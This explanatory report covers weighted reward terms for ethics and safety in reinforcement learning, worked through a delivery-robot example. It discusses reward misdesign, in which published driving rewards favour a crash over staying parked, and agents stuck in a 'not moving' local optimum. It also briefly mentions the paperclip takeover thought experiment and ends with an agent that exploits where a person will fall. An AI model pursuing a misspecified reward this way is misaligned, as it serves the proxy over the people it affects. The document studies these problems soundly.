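# Weighted reward terms for ethics and safety in reinforcement learning, and the effect of splitting them across several agents

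## What is a weighted reward, and what does it mean to split it across agents?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. A designer writes a rule that turns events into numbers, and the agent shifts towards the behaviour that brought more reward, without being shown the correct action. Often the designer cares about several things, such as a car arriving quickly and not hitting anybody. The designer then usually writes one number for each concern, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results.

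Ethical and safety priorities often enter the reward as terms in a weighted sum. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, describes work on "low-impact" agents, which pursue a main goal while disturbing the rest of the world as little as possible. It notes that this work has typically combined the two aims in a plain weighted sum.

One proposal for improving on the weighted sum is to give each term, or each set of weights, its own agent. This might prevent learning from settling on a mediocre behaviour that small steps cannot improve. However, "agent" has at least three meanings in this proposal, and the benefit is more plausible under some than under others.

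### States, actions and returns

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. At every step the world is in some state, such as the car's position and speed and whatever is in front of it. The agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't affect what happens next. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

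Rewards arrive one at a time, but what the agent maximises is their total, the return, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

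Most tasks involve chance, so the agent tries to maximize the expected return, which is the average over what might happen. Many learning methods do this by estimating Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It therefore depends on what the agent is assumed to do afterwards as well as on the action itself.

### The reward vector and its weights

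A designer with several concerns can keep them apart in a reward vector (r1, r2, …, rn), with one reward term for each concern. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use the example of a reservoir with a power plant, where the terms might be electricity produced, irrigation demand left unmet and floods. The value of a policy is then a list of numbers, and lists do not rank themselves. One policy yields more electricity, another fewer floods, and neither is better until somebody decides how much electricity a flood is worth. The weighted sum records that decision:

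R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wn·rn

Researchers call this linear scalarisation. Hayes and colleagues assume the weights are positive and add up to 1. Fixing the sum at 1 is just a convenience, because doubling every weight doubles every policy's score without changing the ranking, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

A weighted sum is practical because it turns a problem with many objectives into an ordinary problem with one, so any standard algorithm can run on it. This works because sums and averages are linear, so weighting the rewards at each step gives the same total as weighting the complete returns, provided all terms share one discount factor. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on serving people with differing values, credits the sum with this simplicity but adds that it may fail to capture the behaviour its designer intended.

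Researchers commonly build the reward for self-driving cars as a linear combination of terms, according to *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021). The most common safety term is collisions, and the most common efficiency term is speed. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), the reward is minus a weighted sum of penalties for collisions, for departing from the desired speed, and for needless lane changes and accelerations. The five weights are 1, 0.5, 20, 0.01 and 0.01, with the largest on the terms for avoiding collisions and obstacles.

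Each weight multiplies a term that has its own scale, so although the largest weight is 2,000 times the smallest, this doesn't mean that safety matters 2,000 times as much as comfort. If acceleration were measured in different units, its weight would have to change even if nobody's values did. Smith and colleagues list this among the unsolved difficulties of their approach, because when there are several values, one will dominate the others unless something sets their relative scales.

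The rest of this report uses one small example. On each trip, a delivery robot can take a fast route, take a middle route or stay at home. Each option earns some pay and does some harm to passers-by, measured on a scale fixed in advance. The robot's reward is pay minus w times harm.

| Option | Pay | Harm | Reward at w = 1 | Reward at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 4 | 6 | −6 |
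| Middle route | 4 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trip involves a single decision, so the return is just the reward, with no discounting. In the notation above, r1 is pay, r2 is minus harm, w1 is 1 and w2 is w. The weight w is the amount of pay that makes up for one unit of harm. The robot takes the fast route at w = 1 and stays at home at w = 4, with the same streets and learning method.

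### Pareto optima, local optima and Nash equilibria

Discussions of splitting a reward across agents involve three different senses of being unable to do better, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no objective can be improved without worsening another, regardless of how the objectives are weighted. All three of the robot's routes are Pareto optimal because more pay always comes with more harm. A fourth route with pay 4 and harm 3 would not be Pareto optimal, because the middle route has the same pay and does less harm.

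A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a better policy exists further away. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will end on the nearest hillock, even if there is a mountain behind it. A learning method that makes larger changes to the policy can escape some local optima, so whether a policy is a local optimum depends on both the reward and the learning method.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each of two or more agents, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two commuters with the same origin and destination. A taxi costs 20, or 10 each if they share it, and takes 10 units of time. The train costs 5 each and takes 30. Suppose, for illustration, that both commuters value a unit of time at half a unit of money. Each commuter's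 weighted total of money and time is then 15 for the shared taxi, 20 for the train, and 25 for a taxi alone. If both take the train, neither gains by switching alone, because that raises the switcher's total from 20 to 25. Sharing the taxi is also an equilibrium, and both would be better off there, but reaching it from the train requires both to switch at once, and a larger change by one commuter would not help.

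### Why the robot might stay at home

Suppose the delivery robot never leaves the house and its owner is unhappy about it. At least three unrelated faults can cause this, and each needs a different fix.

The weights may state the wrong goal. Suppose the owner would accept a unit of harm for a unit of pay, but the designer wrote w = 4. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the robot has already learnt perfectly the task it was given. In autonomous driving, the error tends to be towards recklessness. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took reward functions from published research and used them to score two imaginary trips, a comparison that takes a few minutes by hand. In one trip the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. The calculation was possible for nine of the reward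 functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where safe driving is not the aim, and the scoring leaves out discounting, which nearly all of the original studies applied in training.

It may also be that no weights can express the goal. Suppose the owner wants as much pay as possible with harm no higher than 2, which describes the middle route. As the designer varies w, the robot switches between the fast route and home, because no value of w makes the middle route its best choice. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward can stand in for a goal built from several rewards only if that goal is itself a weighted sum of them. "Earn the most, provided that harm stays under a limit" is not a weighted sum, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every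 policy meets anyway. Their standard is strict, because the single reward must rank all policies as the goal does, not just put the right policy on top. They argue that in complex tasks the learner rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking among imperfect ones decides what people get. That seems right for most systems anyone would worry about.

The remaining possibility is that the goal is right but learning gets stuck. Suppose the owner wants w = 1, which makes the fast route best. Early in training, the robot steers badly and does far more harm on the fast route than the 4 in the table. Its trips score below zero and staying home scores zero, so it stays home and never gets the practice that would have made the trips worthwhile. Knox and colleagues discuss this scenario as an objection to heavy collision penalties, which could leave a car in a "conservative local optimum of not moving".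 They propose keeping the true penalty and helping the learner through this early stage with a better starting policy or with temporary extra rewards that fade out as its driving improves.

One way to tell whether the learning or the reward is at fault is to ask what a perfect optimiser would do with the reward as written. If it would take the fast route while the actual robot sits at home, learning is stuck. If the perfect optimiser would also do something unwanted, the reward is at fault, and the next step is to find out whether any other weights would fix it. Nobody has a perfect optimiser for a car in city traffic, which is one reason for scoring whole imagined trips by hand.

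Even if splitting a reward across agents keeps learning from getting stuck in local optima, it does not correct a designer's wrong choice of weight for harm. Showing that a split system earned more reward also does not show that the reward function favored the right behavior.

### What exactly gets split

Proposals called "splitting" differ in what they change. Some change how the agent computes its values, some change which moves a search will accept, and some change who controls which action. There is no reason to expect the same conclusion to hold for all of them.

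The design closest to the plain sum still has one robot with one set of wheels. Inside it, every reward term has a learner of its own, an adviser, which estimates Q-values for that term and does not act. An aggregator then combines the estimates and picks the action. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an arrangement of this kind, and Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a general version in which the aggregator takes the action with the highest weighted total:

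Q(s, a) = w1·Q1(s, a) + … + wn·Qn(s, a)

For the delivery robot at w = 1, the pay adviser reports 10, 4 and 0 for the three options, and the harm adviser reports −4, −2 and 0. The aggregator adds these to get 6, 2 and 0, the same totals as before. With w = 4, the robot would again stay at home.

So far the split has made no difference, because the trip ends after one decision. In longer tasks, every adviser's estimate depends on an assumption about what the robot will do next. If each assumes that the robot will go on to serve its own term, the sum of their estimates is too high. The robot can then get stuck in an attractor, a state in which it waits forever. Designers hope that splitting the reward will make the problem simpler. An adviser that handles only pay can ignore the pedestrians, and Russell and Zimdars point out that some advisers can therefore work with a much smaller description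 of the world. The reduction can be large. The maze game on which Laroche and colleagues test their designs, with 75 possible fruits and two roaming ghosts, has about 10²⁸ states.

Another proposal uses no advisers and keeps the terms separate while the learner searches for a policy. Optimisation researchers call this multiobjectivization, which means recasting a problem with one objective as a problem with several. *Multiobjectivization by decomposition of scalar cost functions* distinguishes adding new objectives from breaking up the original one, and the second approach is the relevant one for a weighted sum. Suppose a search accepts only moves to policies that are no worse than its current one. At w = 1, it will refuse to move from the fast route, which scores 6, to the middle route, which scores 2. If pay and harm are kept separate, the middle route is neither better nor worse than the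 fast one, since it has lower pay but does less harm, and a search that allows such incomparable moves may take it. From there it might reach policies that it could not reach using the sum. *Multi-Objectivizing Software Configuration Tuning (for a single performance concern)* (2021) gives this as the motive for the technique. Allowing incomparable moves can also lead a search away from a good policy, and *Empirical Study on the Benefits of Multiobjectivization for Solving Single-Objective Problems* (2020) cites earlier work that found the technique can hurt a search as well as help it.

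A similar approach trains several complete copies of the agent separately, each on its own reward or its own weights. One copy of the robot learns at w = 1 and another at w = 4, and the owner decides afterwards which to send out. The copies can also be blended. *Rewarded soups* (2023) fine-tunes copies of a neural network on different rewards and then interpolates between them. (The "weights" in that paper's subtitle are the network's internal parameters and are unrelated to the w in the robot's reward.) Training copies helps against wrong weights, because the owner can compare the consequences of several weights on harm before choosing one. The benefit for stuck learning is less obvious, because each copy still learns from an ordinary single reward and can get stuck on its own.

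Finally, the agents may be fully separate and act in the same world at the same time. If two delivery robots share the same streets, one with w = 1 and one with w = 4, the first takes the fast route and the second stays at home. Passers-by still suffer a harm of 4, because the cautious robot controls only its own movements. If the robots can also get in each other's way, what each one earns depends on what both do, as with the two commuters, and the question becomes which equilibrium they reach rather than which policy is best. Much then depends on which agent receives which reward. *MOMAland* (2024), a set of test environments for this kind of problem, distinguishes teams whose members all receive the same reward vector from groups in which each agent receives its own. For a team, the Pareto optima remain a natural target. *MOMAland* reports little work so far on the case where each agent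 has its own rewards and nobody knows in advance how the agents' users will weigh them.

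## Which ethical and safety priorities can a weighted sum express?

A weighted sum gives each concern a fixed weight. For the delivery robot, the tenth unit of harm on a trip lowers the sum by the same w as the first. Rădulescu and colleagues note that fixed weights fit objectives that are resources people can buy and sell on an open market. A reservoir manager who runs short of electricity, for example, can buy some at the market price. Harm to passers-by has no market price, and many common ideas about it, such as "never more than this much" or "safety first", don't take the form of a fixed weight. Some of these ideas still lead to the same behaviour as a fixed weight would, but others never do.

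### The route that no weight selects

If harm is limited to 2, the owner wants the middle route. That route scores 4 − 2w, while the fast route scores 10 − 4w and staying at home scores 0. The middle route beats the fast route only if w is above 3 and beats staying at home only if w is below 2, so no weight makes the robot choose it. At w = 2.5, where the robot switches from the fast route to staying at home, those two options both score 0 and the middle route scores −1.

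The reason is visible on a plot with harm on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. At a harm of 2, a straight line from home to the fast route is at a pay of 5, and the middle route, which pays 4, lies below it. For any given w, options with equal reward lie on a straight line of slope w, and moving that line upwards raises the reward. The best option is the last one the line touches as it moves up, which is always on the outer boundary. It is never the middle route, because the line passes the middle route before it reaches at least one of the other two.

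Researchers call this boundary the convex hull. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that the term is narrower here than in geometry and covers only the points that are best for some set of weights. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) state in *Scalar reward is not enough* that, for any number of objectives, no linear weighting favours outcomes where the set of Pareto optima curves inwards.

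If the middle route had a reward of 6 instead of 4, it would lie above the line, and any w between 2 and 3 would select it, even though the owner's priority would be the same. Whether a weighted sum can select a given compromise therefore depends on how it compares with the other available routes, which the designer often doesn't know before training.

### Averages and single trips

Instead of taking the same option on every trip, the robot could flip a coin, taking the fast route on heads and staying at home on tails. Its average pay would be 5 and its average harm 2, which is one more unit of pay than the middle route for the same harm. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains the general result that mixing two policies at random mixes their expected returns in the same proportions. Random mixing therefore fills the dents when returns are averaged. Hayes and colleagues point out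 that if random policies are allowed, a set containing a best policy for every weighting is enough to build the best policies for curved utilities too, provided that the utility rises with every objective.

A weighted sum still cannot single out the coin flip. At w = 2.5, the fast route, home and every mixture of the two score 0, and at any other weight one of the pure options scores highest. Somebody has to choose the odds separately. That is easy with three routes, but in a review of multi-objective methods from an ethical perspective, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) cite work by Lu and colleagues showing that finding the odds that produce a particular combination of values is infeasible in practice.

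A more basic objection is that half of the coin-flipping robot's trips do a harm of 4. A person hurt on one of those trips is not helped by the robot staying indoors another day. Whether the coin flip is better than the middle route depends on whether the owner cares about results averaged over many trips or about the result of each trip.

To write this down, researchers use a utility function u, a rule that turns the totals for pay and harm into one number. Let G be the list of total returns from one run, or episode, and let E[ ] stand for the average over many runs. The two standard criteria differ in the order of the operations:

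Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[G])

Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(G)]

Under SER, the designer averages the returns and then applies the utility, while under ESR the designer applies the utility to each run before averaging. For example, the utility could equal the trip's pay if harm is at most 2, and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Middle route | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between fast route and home | 5 | 0 |
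| Fast route | 0 | 0 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |

The coin flip is the best policy under SER and worthless under ESR, because heads breaks the limit and tails earns nothing. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon give a similar case in which a delivery company wants to neglect neither of its two large clients. If a truck serves one client for a whole run and the other for the next, the service is fair on average, but in every run one client receives nothing and may end the contract. The company can avoid this if the truck keeps track of its deliveries and alternates between the clients within each run.

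With a weighted sum, the order of averaging and scoring makes no difference, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. Averaging the coin flip's returns first gives 5 − 2w. Scoring each trip first gives 10 − 4w and 0, which also average to 5 − 2w.

For the same reason, a weighted sum of task reward and harm cannot express a limit on the harm done in each trip. Suppose two routes both earn a task reward of 4 per trip. One does a harm of 2 on every trip, and the other does no harm on half of its trips and a harm of 4 on the rest. Both average 4 − 2w for any harm weight w, but the second route breaks a limit of 2 on half of its trips. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) point out that the usual chart for comparing safe agents, which plots average return against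 average violations, cannot show whether an agent keeps a limit in each episode. They argue for scoring each episode separately, and they test the idea in the survival game Craftax.

The right criterion depends on the application. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre et al., 2026) assigns SER to a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use and delay, and ESR to a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. Most ethical limits on harm to individuals seem closer to the patient's case, because the people harmed in bad runs are usually not the ones who benefit from good runs.

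### Harm on several timescales

A designer can also apply the utility u to the reward vector at each step before summing, and maximise the expected value of u(R0) + γ·u(R1) + γ²·u(R2) + …, where R0, R1, … are the reward vectors at successive steps. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car collision, where the risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, and many gentle bumps do not add up to one violent crash. A weighted sum can express this if the designer calculates the injury risk at each step and adds it as another weighted reward term.

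In this August 2026 workshop paper, they mainly argue that one problem can involve several timescales at once. They simulate a firm where three workers share three tasks involving toxic substances for 30 days. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity (70, 25 or 10) multiplied by a factor for lack of skill (0.25, 0.4 or 0.8), plus random noise. The utilities fall most steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and 400 in a month.

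Mertens and colleagues trained a scheduler on each criterion. With the utility applied day by day, the scheduler kept workers on the tasks that matched their skill. With the utility applied to each month's total, it rotated the workers, with everybody near 400 and some days over the daily limit. Under SER, it rotated the two more skilled workers and left the least skilled one with the heavy exposure. Multiplying all three utilities together made the scheduler put the least skilled worker on the worst task even more often.

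The third worker is sacrificed partly because no schedule keeps everybody's average doses within both the daily and monthly limits. Only the most skilled worker can do the most toxic task within the daily limit, at an average dose of 17.5, but thirty days of it come to 525, far above the monthly limit. A designer who checked only one limit could miss the conflict. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more workers or better protection. The chosen utility also contributes to the sacrifice. It is an S-shaped curve that flattens out, so once a worker is far over the limit, more exposure barely lowers the score.

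Mertens and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It used three random seeds, and each criterion had its own learning algorithm, so the schedules may differ partly because the algorithms differ. The conflict between the limits follows from the doses and does not depend on the training.

### Strict priorities and limits

"Safety first", taken literally, is a strict priority order, which theorists call lexicographic because it works the way a dictionary sorts words. It ranks options by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. If avoiding harm comes first and pay second, the robot stays at home however much a trip pays.

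A finite weight can reproduce this priority order. At any w above 3, the reward ranks home first, the middle route second and the fast route last. A large enough weight exists whenever the possible gain in the less important objective has a maximum and differences in the more important one have a minimum size. Any weight greater than the largest possible gain in pay divided by the smallest possible difference in harm is enough. For the three routes, that bound is 10 divided by 2, or 5.

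*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives a practical example with language models that search for information. Their reward is a score between 0 and 1 for the answer plus 0.25 times a score between 0 and 1 for progress in the search. The progress bonus can never exceed 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. However, the bonus can reverse the order of two answers whose scores differ by less than 0.25. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search gets 0.85 in total and outranks an answer that scores 0.8 after a search that scores 0.

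The ethical weight applies the same idea. It is a weight on the ethical term large enough that the best policy under the weighted sum is also the ethical one. This is guaranteed only for the options that existed when the designer calculated the weight. If a new trip becomes available with a reward of 100 and a harm of 4, a robot with w = 4 will score it at 100 − 4 × 4 = 84 and take it.

When policies can be random, the difference in harm between two policies can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the robot takes the fast route with probability 0.501 and otherwise stays at home. Its average task reward is 5.01 and its average harm is 2.004. A strict priority order on averages ranks the middle route higher because its harm is lower by 0.004. A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if w exceeds 252.5. With a probability of 0.5001, w has to exceed about 2,500, and the required weight grows without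 limit as the probability approaches one half. A finite weight can therefore rank the right policy first without ranking all policies as the priority order would.

Under a limit on harm, by contrast, harm below the limit doesn't matter, and no amount of pay makes up for harm above it. With a limit of 2, the owner prefers the middle route to staying home, and staying home to the fast route. No single weight w in the sum of pay and harm can produce both preferences, because the first requires w below 2 and the second requires w above 2.5.

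However, instead of changing the weight, the designer could replace the harm term with a breach term, which is −1 if the trip's harm exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. With a weight of 7 on this term, the fast route scores 3, the middle route 4 and home 0, so the robot takes the middle route, as it does at any weight above 6. The reward is still a weighted sum, but the new term changes the convex hull, which limits which outcomes a designer can get from a given set of terms.

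On a trip of many steps, the difficulty is that a breach depends on all the harm so far. Singh and colleagues use a standard device to deal with this. At every step they pay the agent the change in utility that the step has caused:

reward at step t = u(totals up to t) − u(totals up to t − 1)

For example, a robot crosses three streets under the earlier utility, which equals its total pay if total harm is at most 2 and 0 otherwise. Its reward for each street is the change in utility. On the first street it earns 3 and causes 1 harm, so utility rises from 0 to 3 and the reward is 3. On the second it earns 5 and causes 1 more harm, for a reward of 5. On the third it earns 2 and causes 2 harm, which brings total harm to 4 and utility down to 0, so the reward is −8. The rewards add up to 0, the utility of the whole trip, but this equality is exact only without discounting. The agent must observe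 its running totals of pay and harm, because the right action depends on how much of the harm limit is left.

### Is a single number enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a scalar reward, a single number at each step, is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. For example, an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects may have to learn to navigate, use tools and persuade people to help. They added that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as attitudes to risk. In their view, methods designed for several objectives solve special cases of reward maximisation.

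Vamplew and colleagues replied that a weighted sum cannot find outcomes in the hollows of the trade-off curve or represent a strict priority order. The objection holds for weighted sums of given terms, but it doesn't rule out scalar rewards in general. For example, a scalar reward of 1 for the middle route and 0 for everything else makes the middle route optimal. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some scalar reward makes that policy optimal. But to write such a reward, the designer must already know which policy is wanted, which leaves little to learn.

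The two sides also disagree about which framework is more general. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar reward is a reward vector of length one, so methods for vector rewards also work for scalar rewards, but not vice versa. This is true of the reward signals, but an agent with a vector reward still needs a rule for choosing between actions, and most of the disagreement is about what form that rule can take.

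Their argument based on changing priorities seems stronger. An agent that receives only a total of 6 cannot tell whether it came from a task reward of 10 and a harm penalty of 4 or from a task reward of 6 and no harm. If the owner later increases the weight on harm, the agent can make little use of its past experience. An agent that receives the terms separately can reuse all of its experience and can learn policies for several sets of weights at once.

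Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. This is good evidence about how evolution builds animals but weak evidence about what a scalar reward could achieve, and they accept that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones. On safety, they compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips. A vector of rewards avoids that outcome only if its designer includes a term for people, and a designer can forget that term whether the reward is a vector or a scalar. A vector does make the trade-off easier to inspect afterwards, and Vamplew and colleagues claim no guarantee beyond that for superhuman systems.

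### What the theorems assume

The tasks a scalar reward can express depend on what the reward may take into account. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. It also gives efficient algorithms for deciding whether a Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, constructing one.

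In a version of one of its counterexamples, the robot should go out on one side of the street and come back on the other, so that no household hears it twice. It can go out on the left and back on the right, or the reverse. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then left and right must be equally good on the way out, and equally good on the way back. Going left both times is then also optimal, although the rule forbids it. A Markov reward can express the rule if the state includes the side that the robot used on the way out.

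Skalse and Abate's theorem about ranking policies keeps the states fixed. Besides limits on an expected total, it excludes strict priority orders and maximising the worst-performing objective, again except in degenerate cases. They describe it as related to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which gives conditions under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

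A cautious owner might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference with a concave utility, which rises more slowly as the total return grows. Skalse and Abate also show that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has returns equal to such a utility of the original returns for every possible course of events. This conflicts with what Silver and his co-authors say about risk only if the reward must be Markov in the original states. If the agent can see its running total, the change-in-utility reward produces the cautious behaviour.

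Some safety instructions concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate's example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". An ordinary reward can express this instruction in any one known environment, but no single reward can express it in all environments. To write the reward for a particular environment, the designer would have to list every state from which the agent can return, which a learning system is supposed to make unnecessary.

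Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what preferences must be like for a scalar reward to capture them. They start from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: any two prospects are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: preferring A to B means also preferring a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
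- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these four axioms can be expressed by a scalar reward, the change in utility at each step, but this reward may depend on the entire history. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. It requires that putting the same event before two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor, which may depend on the event. Given their assumptions about what a goal is, a Markov reward can express a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms.

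These axioms distinguish between the two kinds of harm limit. If the owner limits average harm to 2, staying at home is better than the fast route, which breaks the limit. Mixing each option equally with staying at home reverses this preference. Staying at home mixed with itself still pays 0, while a coin flip between the fast route and staying at home keeps the limit and pays 5. Independence therefore fails, and no scalar reward reproduces the owner's ranking, with or without memory. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. By contrast, a utility that scores each trip separately satisfies all four original axioms, because it ranks policies by expected utility. The limit on each trip, which no weighted sum of pay and harm could express, therefore has a scalar reward as long as the agent keeps count.

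Strict priority orders violate continuity. Suppose a harmless trip with a reward of 10 is better than staying at home, and staying at home is better than the fast route. Under a strict order, no gamble between the harmless trip and the fast route is exactly as good as staying at home, because even a one-in-a-million chance of the fast route makes the gamble worse. A defender of scalar reward can fairly reply that nobody lives like this, and that a robot that did would never leave the house. This is a good objection to always putting expected harm first, but a weaker one to a priority that applies only above some level of risk. That kind of priority is a limit on expected harm, which violates independence instead of continuity.

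Completeness raises a different problem, because a person may have no preference between virtues such as justice and mercy, which is not the same as finding them equally good. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on this point. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that accepting a scalar reward as a full account of goals rules out values that are incomparable or lack a common measure. A designer can still set a weight for justice against mercy, and the agent will act on it as it would on any other weight.

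## How are the weights chosen, and what goes wrong?

Most designers choose weights by hand. They try some values, train the agent, look at what it does and adjust. In a small world whose rules are fully known, they can calculate a weight instead. The choice matters because changing the reward is the most common way to build an ethical agent. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists 22 papers that change the reward function and eight that change the policy. It also reports that researchers usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethical component, so many published successes show only that some weight on ethics works better than none.

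### Calculating the smallest sufficient weight

*Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, presents a method called ethical embedding. The method takes the reward terms as given and calculates the weight that combines them.

The ethical term has two parts. A normative part penalises forbidden acts and is never positive, while an evaluative part rewards praiseworthy acts and is never negative. The agent's reward at each step is then

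R = task reward + w · (normative reward + evaluative reward)

The designer next needs a reference policy, which is the behaviour the agent should learn. The method keeps only the policies that both minimise penalties and maximise praise, then picks the one with the highest task return. This is the strict priority order from the previous section, with ethics first and the task second.

What remains is to find a weight at which the reference policy is also the best policy under the sum. Write T* and E* for the task return and ethical return of the reference, and T and E for those of some rival. The reference wins if T* + w·E* is greater than T + w·E, which rearranges to

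w > (T − T*) / (E* − E)

The numerator is the task return the agent gives up by following the reference instead of the rival, and the denominator is the ethical return it gains. The weight has to exceed this ratio for every rival with a lower ethical return. Rivals with the same ethical return as the reference can be ignored, because the reference has the highest task return among them.

For the delivery robot, the ethical term is minus harm, and the reference policy is to stay at home.

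| Rival | Task return given up | Ethical return gained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Middle route | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The largest ratio is 2.5, which matches the switching point in the previous section.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight always exists in a finite world if an ethical policy exists. A finite world has a finite number of policies that always take the same action in the same state. Each unethical one has a finite ratio, so any weight above the largest of these ratios is sufficient.

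Checking every policy would take far too long in most worlds, so the algorithm computes only the policies that are best for some w, which form part of the convex hull. It then compares the two most ethical of these policies to find the threshold. Both must be on the hull, or the threshold can be too low. The robot's second most ethical option overall is the middle route, which would give a threshold of 2. But at w = 2.2 the fast route scores 1.2 and home scores 0, so the robot would still go out. The middle route isn't on the hull, so the algorithm excludes it and gets the correct threshold of 2.5.

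Their worked example is a game about litter. Two agents walk along neighbouring paths, and rubbish blocks the way of the one that learns. It can throw the rubbish aside, possibly hitting the other agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. It loses 1 point per step and gets 20 for arriving. The ethical term gives 10 for using the bin and −10 for hitting the other agent. With a discount factor of 0.7, three policies are on the hull:

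| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Always take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The last threshold is (1.43 − 0.59) / (2.4 − 1.2) = 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained an agent at w = 0.71, and it took fewer than 1,500 episodes to settle on using the bin.

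That is a success for the method, but at the smallest sufficient weight, w = 0.71, the bin policy's total return is only slightly higher than the runner-up's (2.294 versus 2.282). A simple learner can detect this half-percent difference in a tiny grid. A neural network with noisy estimates could easily settle on the runner-up, because the method guarantees only that the bin policy is best, not that the agent will find it.

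### A weight for every state

The returns in the formula depend on where the agent is, so the required weight does too. For example, in the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) ran the embedding algorithm on a seven-by-seven grid where an agent delivers a parcel across a narrow bridge. The agent might push somebody off the bridge, and somebody might fall into the water and drown unless the agent helps. The smallest sufficient weight was 0.53 when judged only from the start state, but 3.56 when judged from all states.

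The state that needs the highest weight is one in which the agent is about to deliver the parcel but has to turn back for a rescue. To see why in a simplified case, suppose that γ = 0.9, that a delivery and a rescue are each worth 1, and that the trip ends with the delivery. The start, the destination and the person in the water are all ten steps apart.

From the start, going straight to the destination is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Rescuing the person first earns an ethical return of 0.35 but delays the delivery to the twentieth step, when it is worth 0.12. The required weight is therefore (0.35 − 0.12) / 0.35, or about 0.65. One step from the destination, immediate delivery is worth 0.9. Turning back still earns 0.35 for the rescue and 0.12 for the later delivery, so the required weight is (0.9 − 0.12) / 0.35, or about 2.2. The second weight is higher because the agent loses more by delaying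 a delivery it has nearly completed.

If everything goes to plan, the lower weight is enough, because a plan that is best from the start remains best at every point along its own path. The higher weight is for states that the agent reaches by mistake or through an event the plan did not include. People usually want safety rules for those situations, so it seems wrong to judge an ethical weight from the start state alone.

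Dargasz trained the agent at 3.45, slightly below the calculated 3.56. Over 1,000 test episodes it delivered every parcel and pushed nobody, and it made 874 rescues in the 874 episodes in which somebody fell in. It had learned where the person would fall and went there to wait.

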